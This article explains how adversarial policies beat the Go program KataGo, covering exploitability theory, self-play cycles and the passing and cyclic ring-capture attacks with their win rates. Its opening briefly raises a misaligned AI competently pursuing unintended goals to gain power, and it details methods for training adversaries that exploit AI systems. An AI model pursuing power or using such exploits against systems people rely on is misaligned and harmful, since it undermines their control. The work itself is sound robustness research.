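# Exploitable blind spots in superhuman game-playing systems and what they imply

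## Go, the program KataGo and what "superhuman" means

A blind spot in a game-playing system is a type of situation in which the system, though generally strong, reliably makes serious errors that much weaker players avoid. The clearest known case comes from the board game Go, which programs have played better than any human for about a decade. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, loses to strange strategies that fail against ordinary amateurs.

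People have drawn general conclusions about very capable AI from this case. Some concern how evenly a system's competence is spread across the situations it meets. Others concern whether blind spots would hinder a misaligned system, one that competently pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, in gaining power, and whether people could use those blind spots against it. These conclusions all depend on the claim that KataGo plays better than people, so it helps to know what the program does and what evidence supports that claim.

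### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid of lines, and Black moves first. A stone stays where it was placed unless the opponent captures it. Each empty crossing directly next to a stone along a line is a liberty of that stone. A lone stone has four liberties away from the edge and two in a corner. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along a line form a group and share their liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the player captures the whole group, whatever its size, and removes it from the board.

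Much of the skill in a fight is therefore counting liberties. When two opposing groups trap each other, the one with fewer liberties is usually captured, and a player who miscounts can lose a quarter of the board in one move.

A group is permanently safe once it encloses two separate empty spaces, which players call eyes. In the diagram below, X is Black, O is White and the bottom row is the edge of the board.

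```
.  O  O  O  O  O  .
O  X  X  X  X  X  O
O  X  .  X  .  X  O
```

White has filled all of the black group's liberties except its two eyes. To capture the group, White would have to fill both, but a white stone in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because Black still has the other eye. If the group had only one eye, White could capture it by playing there, since that stone would take its last liberty. Good players seldom play such sequences out. They call a group alive if it can make two eyes whatever the opponent does, and dead if it cannot.

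A player may also pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores one point for each of its stones on the board and each empty crossing that only its stones surround. Before counting, people normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version written for computers, which skips this step and counts every stone still on the board as alive. A player who passes before capturing the opponent's dead stones can therefore lose a game that a human referee would award to them.

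Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives about seven points in compensation in an even game. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one plays Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board, and White gives up nearly all of the compensation.

### How the program chooses a move

Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many for any computer to work through. The programmer David Wu introduced KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, an earlier program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, it combines a learned evaluation of positions with a limited search of future moves.

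The judgement comes from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training. Given a board position, the network returns a probability for each legal move, which amounts to a guess about where a strong player would go next, and an estimate of the chance of winning from that position. The first AlphaGo, DeepMind's program of 2016, used separate networks for these, called the policy network and the value network. KataGo produces both from a single network, and the two outputs are still called the policy and value heads.

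The looking ahead is Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current board, it picks the move with the highest score, then does the same for the reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result feeds back into the averages of every move along the path. That is one visit. In AlphaZero's version, which KataGo refines, the score of a move *a* is:

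Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimated chance of winning in the positions the search has reached through *a*. P(a) is the probability the policy network assigned to *a*, N is the number of visits so far to the position before the move, n(a) is how many of those visits went on to *a*, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and the second favours moves with a high P(a) and few visits. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

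The first guess strongly affects which moves the search tries. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. An untried move with a policy probability of 0.4 has a second term of 4, so the search will try it at once. If the probability is 0.001, the term is only 0.01, and another move can outweigh it with an estimated winning chance just one percentage point higher. The search may therefore never try the low-probability move. The program also uses its own network to pick the opponent's replies, in effect assuming that the opponent evaluates positions as it does.

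More visits make the program stronger, because following a line of play for a few moves often exposes an error in the network's first guess. But the same network also estimates the positions at the ends of those lines. If it misjudges a whole family of positions in the same way, the search averages many wrong estimates until it reaches a position where the error shows.

### Training by self-play

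KataGo learned by playing itself, starting with a random network that played badly. At every turn, the program ran its search and recorded how the search distributed its visits among the possible moves. It also recorded who won each game. Training then adjusted the policy head to imitate the distribution of visits and the value head to predict the winner. Because the network plays better with search than without it, the policy head was always imitating a slightly stronger player than itself. The improved network made the next round of searches better, and the cycle repeated over millions of games.

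Wu added several features that reduce the computing needed for training. The network also has to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Neither prediction affects play, but a forecast for every point provides far more feedback per game than a single win or loss. Wu also hand-coded some knowledge of Go into the inputs, such as which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a simple running chase. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo overtook two leading open programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after training that would take only 513 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip. The later networks, including the one they attacked, had more than 15,000 such days of training.

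Almost everything the network has learned comes from positions that arise when KataGo plays itself. These positions give it extremely thorough training on the moves strong players make, but not necessarily on moves that no strong player would make.

### How strong the programs are

In March 2016, the public learned that computers could beat the best human Go players when AlphaGo won a five-game match in Seoul 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the most successful professionals of his generation. Until AlphaGo beat a European champion the year before, experts had expected a program to need at least another decade to defeat a professional (Fortune, 2016). Lee won the fourth game after he played a move that AlphaGo had not predicted and the program replied with a series of poor moves. A stronger version won 60 online games without a loss and then, in 2017, beat Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player,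 3–0.

Other developers caught up quickly. In January 2019 Shin Jin-seo, then 18 and South Korea's champion, lost to HanDol, a program from the Korean game publisher NHN. He told Aju News that his generation of professionals would find it "a little difficult" to win even if they worked hard.

By then, matches without a handicap between top humans and top programs had lost most of their interest, and evidence about KataGo's level became less direct. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, and later versions of KataGo are stronger still. The inference that KataGo would also beat top professionals is convincing as far as it goes, but it assumes that whoever beats the winner of a match would also beat the loser.

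KataGo's strength also depends on how much it searches. Without search, it plays the move its policy network rates highest. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked, playing this way, is about as strong as a top-100 European player, who is excellent but would still lose to the world's best. This estimate is loose, because elsewhere in the same paper they call the network without search competitive with top professionals, which is a good deal stronger. They judge it much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits per move, and stronger still with ten million.

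"Superhuman" in this sense describes average-case performance, meaning how well a system does against opponents, including the best humans, who are trying to play good Go. Worst-case performance is how well it does against whichever opponent is worst for it, and wins over professionals measure that only indirectly. Some people dispute whether a program with weak worst-case performance should be called superhuman, but there is no serious doubt that KataGo's average-case performance is superhuman.

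### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three official games against KataGo in Seoul ten years after AlphaGo's match with Lee. He had two handicap stones in every game. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a review on a Go teaching site, the stones and a generous time allowance were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

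The terms were generous to Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090s, graphics cards that a hobbyist can buy. These details come from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in its report on the first game, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). Shin had told reporters that in training he had never beaten KataGo with two stones and had a chance only with three.

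Shin lost the first game, on 17 July, as expected from that record. He said afterwards that KataGo's unusual opening had upset his preparation so badly that he felt like asking for a restart at the third move. He made no clear mistakes in the moves that followed, but his lead shrank. At move 90 he made a slight mistake, which KataGo exploited immediately, and he had to try to kill a white group in the centre to stay in the game. He failed, lost a large group of his own in the corner and resigned.

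Two days later he won by 4.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes how he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settles a large part of the board early, to leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo still made a strong comeback in the middle game, and for a while Shin thought he was losing. He then played the endgame without error. 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) notes that this was the first time a professional had beaten KataGo in an official game, and that Shin received a two-stone handicap.

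Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He again avoided fights and played for secure territory, which 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits for the win.

### Why a handicap win is not an exploit

Shin's 2–1 win seems to reflect his two-stone handicap rather than a hole in KataGo's play or an overestimate of its strength. According to 羊城晚报, two stones are worth a lead of about 17 points. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, so KataGo had won back about 12.5. In the third it won back about 5.5. These figures are rough because a player who is ahead will give up a few points for safety. Still, KataGo reduced Shin's lead in both games he won and erased it in the game he lost.

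Handicaps measure the gap in strength between two players as the number of stones at which they win equally often. For Shin and KataGo, with that hardware and those time limits, the gap seems to be around two stones. Three games are too few for a more precise estimate, and Shin's record in training suggests that the gap may be closer to three.

An exploit, by contrast, would steer the program into a kind of position that it misreads and weaker players do not, and it would need no head start. Settling the board early and avoiding complications makes sense for anyone who starts with a lead over a stronger player, human or machine, because it leaves the stronger side fewer chances to gain. Shin's plan did not require KataGo to misjudge a position, although he did prepare for this particular opponent and one could argue that he avoided fights for that reason. KataGo also remained stronger than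 Shin throughout, and Shin remained stronger than everybody else.

PC Gamer's September 2026 report *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, which drew on the Korea Economic Daily, calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. That can be true only of official matches, since amateurs had already beaten programs of this class without handicap stones.

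## How a weaker player can beat a stronger one

Some amateurs have beaten programs of KataGo's class on even terms, which could not happen if playing strength were a single scale on which the higher-placed player usually wins. Game theory explains how they won and provides a measure of worst-case performance.

### Best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and it may include random choices. A best response to a strategy is one that earns the highest expected payoff against it. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always throws rock is to always throw paper, even if that does badly against other opponents.

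The value of the game is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. If both players use strategies that guarantee this, neither gains by switching alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every finite zero-sum game has such an equilibrium. A player with an equilibrium strategy may miss chances to exploit a weak opponent, but no opponent can push that player's average result below the value.

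Exploitability measures how far a strategy *s* falls short of that guarantee:

exploitability(s) = max over b of u(b, s) − v

Here u(b, s) is the expected payoff of an opponent who plays *b* against *s*, the maximum runs over every strategy *b*, and v is the value of the game to that opponent. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always throws paper beats rock and loses to scissors, earning 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round on average. Always throwing rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always throwing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Mixing the three throws only averages these results, so the most an opponent can expect to earn is 0.1 a round, which is the player's exploitability.

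The opponent who always throws paper has an exploitability of 1, because someone who always throws scissors would win every round. The winner of this match is therefore ten times as exploitable as the loser. It won because always throwing paper, though a very bad strategy in general, works against this particular opponent.

### What an adversary's win rate proves

If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players split the colours evenly, each would average 0.5 under perfect play. A player's exploitability is how far above that average an opponent can score against it. One adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

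The adversary's results give only a lower bound on exploitability, because the formula assumes the best possible opponent and the adversary may not be that good. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have computed exploitability exactly for one two-player form of Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10^14 decision points. Go is far too large for this, so researchers can only train an opponent and see how much it wins.

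Such bounds can be very loose. Timbers and colleagues describe earlier attacks on Slumbot, a strong poker program, in which the attacker chose its bets with a shallow search. The attacker won 522 or 763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, depending on the bet sizes it could use. When it could only check or call until the third round of betting, it won about 4,000. Taking options away cannot improve the best possible response, so the lower figures came from a poor attack and were a poor measure of how well Slumbot defended itself.

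A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe. A successful attack proves a weakness, but only in the exact strategy it faced. Under the definition, the victim's strategy stays fixed while the opponent adapts. This is a good description of a program that its developers have finished training and released, but a much worse one of a person who learns from losing.

KataGo's exploitability was also certain to be above zero because, as Wang and colleagues point out, Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly. They wanted to know how much an adversary could win and how much computation it would need to learn how.

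### What self-play guarantees in theory

It was reasonable to expect self-play to remove large weaknesses. In an idealised version of it, called fictitious play, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as a strategy and plays a best response to it in every round. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that, in zero-sum games, the players' average behaviour converges to a Nash equilibrium.

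Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works through what happens in rock-paper-scissors. Both players throw rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times and so on. The runs keep getting longer, yet the overall frequencies approach one third each:

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
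|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.02 |

By round 900, both players have just thrown scissors 59 times in a row. An opponent could beat this current behaviour every time by throwing rock, but could win almost nothing against moves drawn at random from the whole history. The guarantee covers only the average of all the versions a player has gone through, so the newest version may be as exploitable as possible.

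The guarantee that self-play eventually approaches equilibrium also offers little reassurance, because it can take so long. In 1959 the mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Yuanhao Wang disproved this with a game of ten moves per player in which the distance shrinks only as one over the cube root. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then showed that there is no limit to how slowly it can shrink. In one of their games, with 76 moves per player, it shrinks as one over the eighth root, so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds. They built these games to be difficult and make no claim about Go.

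Fictitious play also needs an exact best response in every round, which no learning program can find in a large game. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies that differ in behaviour, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020).

### Why real self-play can go in circles

In its simplest form, self-play trains a program against its current self, without taking past strategies into account as fictitious play does. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that this assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

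The assumption holds in what Balduzzi and colleagues call transitive games, where every player has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go rest on a similar idea. In cyclic games, the opposite extreme, every player's wins against some opponents are exactly cancelled by losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in the broad class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other.

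Self-play makes no progress on the cyclic part of a game. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that starts with rock learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock to beat scissors. Each version beats the one before, but the program ends up where it started. *GARIP* (2026), which proposes a remedy, shows simple self-play doing even worse in this game, spiralling further from equilibrium.

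One remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) explains that training against an even mixture of all past versions prevents the cycles, but the program then plays many games against opponents too weak to teach it much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) adapted fictitious play to neural networks. The resulting method came close to an equilibrium in a small version of poker, while common learning methods moved away from it. Neither method is guaranteed to work in a game the size of Go, and several researchers suspect that self-play contributed to KataGo's blind spot.

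Balduzzi and colleagues also warn about judging players by their results. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Likewise, a player who seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full.

### Whether cycles disappear among strong players

Before the attacks on KataGo, there was a good argument that the top Go programs were unlikely to be vulnerable in this way. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves name chess and Go as games in which self-play works well. Czarnecki and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Balduzzi, went further and argued that the games people enjoy become more transitive as skill rises.

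"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" compares games of skill to a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and the width at each height represents the amount of non-transitivity. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. The middle is wide because players of moderate skill have many styles that beat some styles and lose to others. The shape narrows again towards the top, where style matters less and the better player nearly always wins.

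"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies at intermediate skill levels, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player communicates an identity number through the order in which it places stones on one half of the board. The player that a prearranged table lists as the loser then loses on purpose. Nobody trying to win would play this way, and the proof doesn't cover the strongest strategies.

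*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) relies on experiments for its claim that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer among the strongest players. The experiments determined who beat whom among about 1,000 players for each of several small games. Most of the players were standard search algorithms with different depths and random seeds. The results showed the expected pattern, but the Go boards were only 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) later found the same pattern in records from two online chess servers, which is better evidence because those games are full-sized chess.

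The claim that cycles of wins (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) become rarer as play improves must be partly true. A strategy with zero exploitability loses to nobody on average, so it can't be part of such a cycle. But it is hard to know how close a given program is to perfect play. KataGo is far better than the best humans, but both may be a long way below perfect play.

The samples, made up of search programs or ordinary chess players, are also unlikely to include a player trained solely to beat one particular strong opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues knew such players exist. They warn that a learning algorithm told to beat a set of opponents may find a very weak strategy that does so, and they mention the exploits people found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

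Wang and colleagues treat their adversaries as evidence against the expectation that games between highly capable players are mostly transitive. The adversaries show that a program that beats every strong player can still lose to a weak one. But a few adversaries do not refute a claim about the game as a whole, and results may still be mostly transitive among highly capable players who are trying to play well.

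### Telling an exploit from better play

A high win rate alone does not show that an adversary has found a blind spot. Anyone with enough computing power could train a Go program that beats KataGo by being the stronger player. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack, even if the new program needed only a fraction of KataGo's training.

They look for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the adversary. If the adversary were generally stronger, it would beat ordinary players too, and there would be no loop. The rock-paper-scissors example has the same structure: always-paper beats the player who favours rock, that player beats always-scissors, and always-scissors beats always-paper.

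Loops among players of similar strength are common and prove little, since some styles do well against others and results vary. The loop involving KataGo is more striking because the gaps in strength are so large. KataGo beats human professionals, but the adversaries that beat it lose to most amateurs. The comparison also has to be between strategies rather than the people using them. A strong amateur who learns the adversaries' trick can still win ordinary games, so counting that person as the adversary would break the loop.

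### The first adversarial policies

The method of training an adversary against a fixed victim came to Go from simulated robotics. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) started from a known weakness of neural networks, which can make gross errors after tiny, deliberate changes to their input. But an attacker can seldom edit what another system sees. For example, a pedestrian cannot alter the pixels in a self-driving car's camera, but can walk in front of the car. Gleave and colleagues asked whether an opponent could cause the same kind of error through its behaviour alone.

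The victims controlled jointed bodies in a physics simulator and had learned through self-play over 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers froze each victim, so only the adversary was learning, and the victim was part of its environment. The adversary had no access to the victim's internal workings. It was rewarded for winning and penalized for losing or drawing, and it trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

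In one game, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% of the time without standing up. It collapsed in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner, replacing what it could see of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. These are the blockers' win rates:

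| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

Seeing its opponent helps the runner against an ordinary blocker but badly hurts it against the adversary. Which blocker is better therefore depends on whether the runner can see it, so no single ranking can describe them. The adversary had found particular postures that disrupt this runner. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games.

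The attack did not always work. In a sumo game where a player who falls loses, the adversary could not lie down, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly when the players had simpler, four-legged bodies, which have fewer joints for an adversary to arrange in confusing ways.

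Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner. The new adversary won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

These victims were far from superhuman, and a two-legged body is easy to topple. Wang and colleagues note that an adversary can often win such games by causing small changes in the victim's movements. A Go program can search ahead before choosing among separate moves, so it was reasonable to expect a harder target.

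### An attack on a copy of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, attacked Go programs trained in the same way as AlphaZero. Their method learns an approximate best response to the victim program. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with tree search, but it predicts the victim's replies with the victim's policy network instead of its own. It therefore looks for moves that work against that particular program.

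The researchers first tested the method on games small enough to compute an exact answer. In seven such games, against fairly good but imperfect strategies, it won between 95% and almost 100% of what a perfect best response would win. This is reassuring, but it cannot show that the method comes as close in Go.

Timbers and colleagues tested their adversary at Go against two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network learned. Each version searched 800 positions per move. The standard version won only 23% of its games against the modified one, but the adversary won roughly 20% of games against the standard version and 40% against the modified one. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the modified version was more exploitable, even though it had won the direct match. The evidence for this is thin because, if the colours were evenly split, winning fewer than half the games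 does not demonstrate any exploitability. Even when two attacks both succeed, their win rates give only lower bounds on exploitability, so the program that loses more often is not necessarily the more exploitable one.

A second experiment was more convincing. The adversary trained first against a version of the victim that made one search simulation per move, then 10, and so on up to 800, instead of facing the full-strength victim from the start. Timbers and colleagues report a resulting win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues estimated from the same experiment's curves that the adversary won 90% of the time against the victim without search and 65% against the victim with 800 visits. Their estimates imply that, with an even split of colours, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.4 without search and at least 0.15 with it.

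A strong Go program could still have a serious weakness, which search reduced but did not remove. The program's strength is less clear. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits it played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The program was also proprietary, so outsiders could not repeat the attack on it.

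## The attacks that beat KataGo

KataGo was a better test than the DeepMind program that Timbers and colleagues attacked, because its strength is well established and anyone can download it and repeat the experiment. Wang and colleagues also expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an adversary against a version of KataGo that could not adapt, an approach that had worked on simulated robots, and combined this with the kind of search KataGo uses.

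"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes two attacks on KataGo. The passing attack gets KataGo to end the game too early, but fails once KataGo searches even a little. The cyclic attack captures a large ring of KataGo's stones and usually wins even when KataGo searches with ten million visits per move.

### How the adversary learned

KataGo's weights, the internal numbers of its network, are public, but the researchers chose not to use them. They limited themselves to gray-box access, meaning they could give the network any position and read its output but could not look inside. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

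The adversary started as a random network that played terribly. Starting from a copy of KataGo would have broken the gray-box rule. Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a better Go player. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about 2% as much computation per position.

The adversary then played many games against KataGo. KataGo learns from both players' turns when it trains by playing itself, but the adversary learned only from its own, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

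The adversary also searched differently, using the victim's own network to predict the victim's replies, as the adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained did. Whenever its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it sampled a reply from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave for that position.

Suppose a move sets a trap that wins if KataGo plays elsewhere and loses if KataGo answers correctly. An ordinary search would find the correct answer and reject the trap. But the adversary's search will estimate that the trap works 95% of the time if KataGo's network gives that answer a probability of 5%.

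This method can mispredict KataGo's replies, because KataGo normally searches before it moves and may find an answer that its network alone would miss. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of these points, which predicts its replies much better. But against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary's search then takes about 4,096 times as much computation, so they used the first method for most of their results.

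Another difficulty is that an untrained adversary learns little from the results if it loses every game to a superhuman opponent. KataGo's training includes an extra task, predicting who will own each point of the board, and this helped because the adversary could learn it even from lost games. The researchers also trained the adversary against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish old versions of the network, so the adversary could start against an early one and move on once it won more than half its games.

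The curriculum for the cyclic attack had 28 stages. The first 11 used successively later networks without search. The rest used the strongest network with visits increasing from 2 to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100 chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train the network it attacked.

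*Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, explains how the attack wins. The adversary secures one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, apart from some scattered weak stones. KataGo could easily capture these stones and win by a wide margin, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and the adversary wins.

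The Tromp-Taylor rules count the adversary's stray stones as alive. KataGo has no stones in the adversary's corner, so the adversary scores every crossing there. The stray stones border the empty areas on KataGo's side, so those areas count for neither player and KataGo scores only its own stones. KataGo's version of the rules removes stray stones from areas that a simple algorithm can prove safe, but KataGo passed before the algorithm could prove its areas safe.

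Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. A neural network can learn to judge such positions correctly. The adversary's network, though far smaller, predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%.

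Some Go players objected that this was not a real exploit, because two people would have agreed to remove the stray stones and KataGo would have won. That is true of human games, and it may explain why nobody noticed the weakness for years. But the researchers had switched off the options that help KataGo play under human scoring, and no rules were more common in its training than the ones they used. KataGo therefore lost games it could easily have won under rules it had learned. The attack is still little evidence of how well KataGo reads a fight.

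A small amount of search stopped the attack. When KataGo had 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% even with exact simulation, and at 32 the attack no longer worked.

These results are much weaker than the ones the team first announced. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported a win rate above 80% against KataGo when it used enough search to be nearly superhuman. David Wu, KataGo's creator, tried to reproduce the attack and found that it worked against the network alone but failed with even a tiny amount of search. The team later repeated its tests with settings closer to those of real matches and published the lower figures.

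The researchers then blocked the attack with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside the territory that is provably its own. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits.

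The patch did create a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. The patched KataGo cannot pass, so when it has no other moves left, it must play there and lose its stones. One adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

### How a ring of stones dies

The researchers trained their next adversary against the patched program. They doubted it would ever succeed and considered cancelling the run, but let it continue because they had idle chips. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

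After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was winning by surrounding large groups that were short of liberties, only some of which were rings. This worked against KataGo's network alone but almost never against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. Towards 500 million, it learned to make the capture unavoidable several moves in advance, and it began to win even when KataGo used search.

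The simplified position below shows how the attack works. X is KataGo, O is the adversary, and the dots and letters are empty intersections. The column of X on the right belongs to a large, safe group, and the adversary's outer stones are safe too.

```
O  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  X
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O  X
O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O  X
O  X  O  .  O  .  O  X  b  X
O  X  O  O  O  O  O  X  O  X
O  X  X  X  X  X  X  X  O  X
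O  O  a  O  O  O  c  O  O  X
O  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  O  X
```

KataGo's ring of 20 stones surrounds a small group, and the adversary's other stones surround the ring. The inner group has two eyes, so KataGo cannot capture it. The ring has no eyes and only three liberties, at a, b and c. KataGo can easily save the ring by playing at b, which connects it to the safe group on the right.

Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere and the adversary takes b. The ring is now lost, because a KataGo stone at a or c would add no liberties. KataGo plays elsewhere twice more, while the adversary takes a and then c, the last liberty, and removes all 20 stones. Those 20 crossings count for the adversary instead of KataGo, which shifts the score by 40 points.

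In real games, the ring usually has more liberties and several possible ways out, and the group inside it often lacks two eyes. That inner group would ordinarily be dead, so surrounding it looks profitable, but it survives because the adversary captures the ring first. Rings also need space, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### One game, move by move

In FAR AI's *Game analysis*, Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert Go player, goes through a typical game. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move against a slightly earlier version of the adversary.

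The adversary opened with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human would also have had a large advantage in that position. At move 20, the adversary started building a small, apparently dead group in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it mostly played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The researchers suspect that this later helped the adversary, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could ignore many of the adversary's moves there.

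At move 74, the adversary started to use its "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves or so, KataGo's stones around them joined into a ring, and the adversary slowly closed in from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring, and the adversary eventually won by 83.5 points.

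Wang and colleagues report that in most of these games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for nearly the whole game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Sometimes it swings wildly first. In another game that FAR AI describes, KataGo had 4,096 visits and lost its ring at move 273:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
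| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

These swings would make sense if KataGo's search only sometimes reached the capture, while its network kept rating the ring as safe. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

### How well the cyclic attack works

The final adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

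| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | no search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | no search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, the adversary did slightly better against the original program than against the patched one, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch. The last two results are less precise because they come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, though even 58% would be very high against a program this strong.

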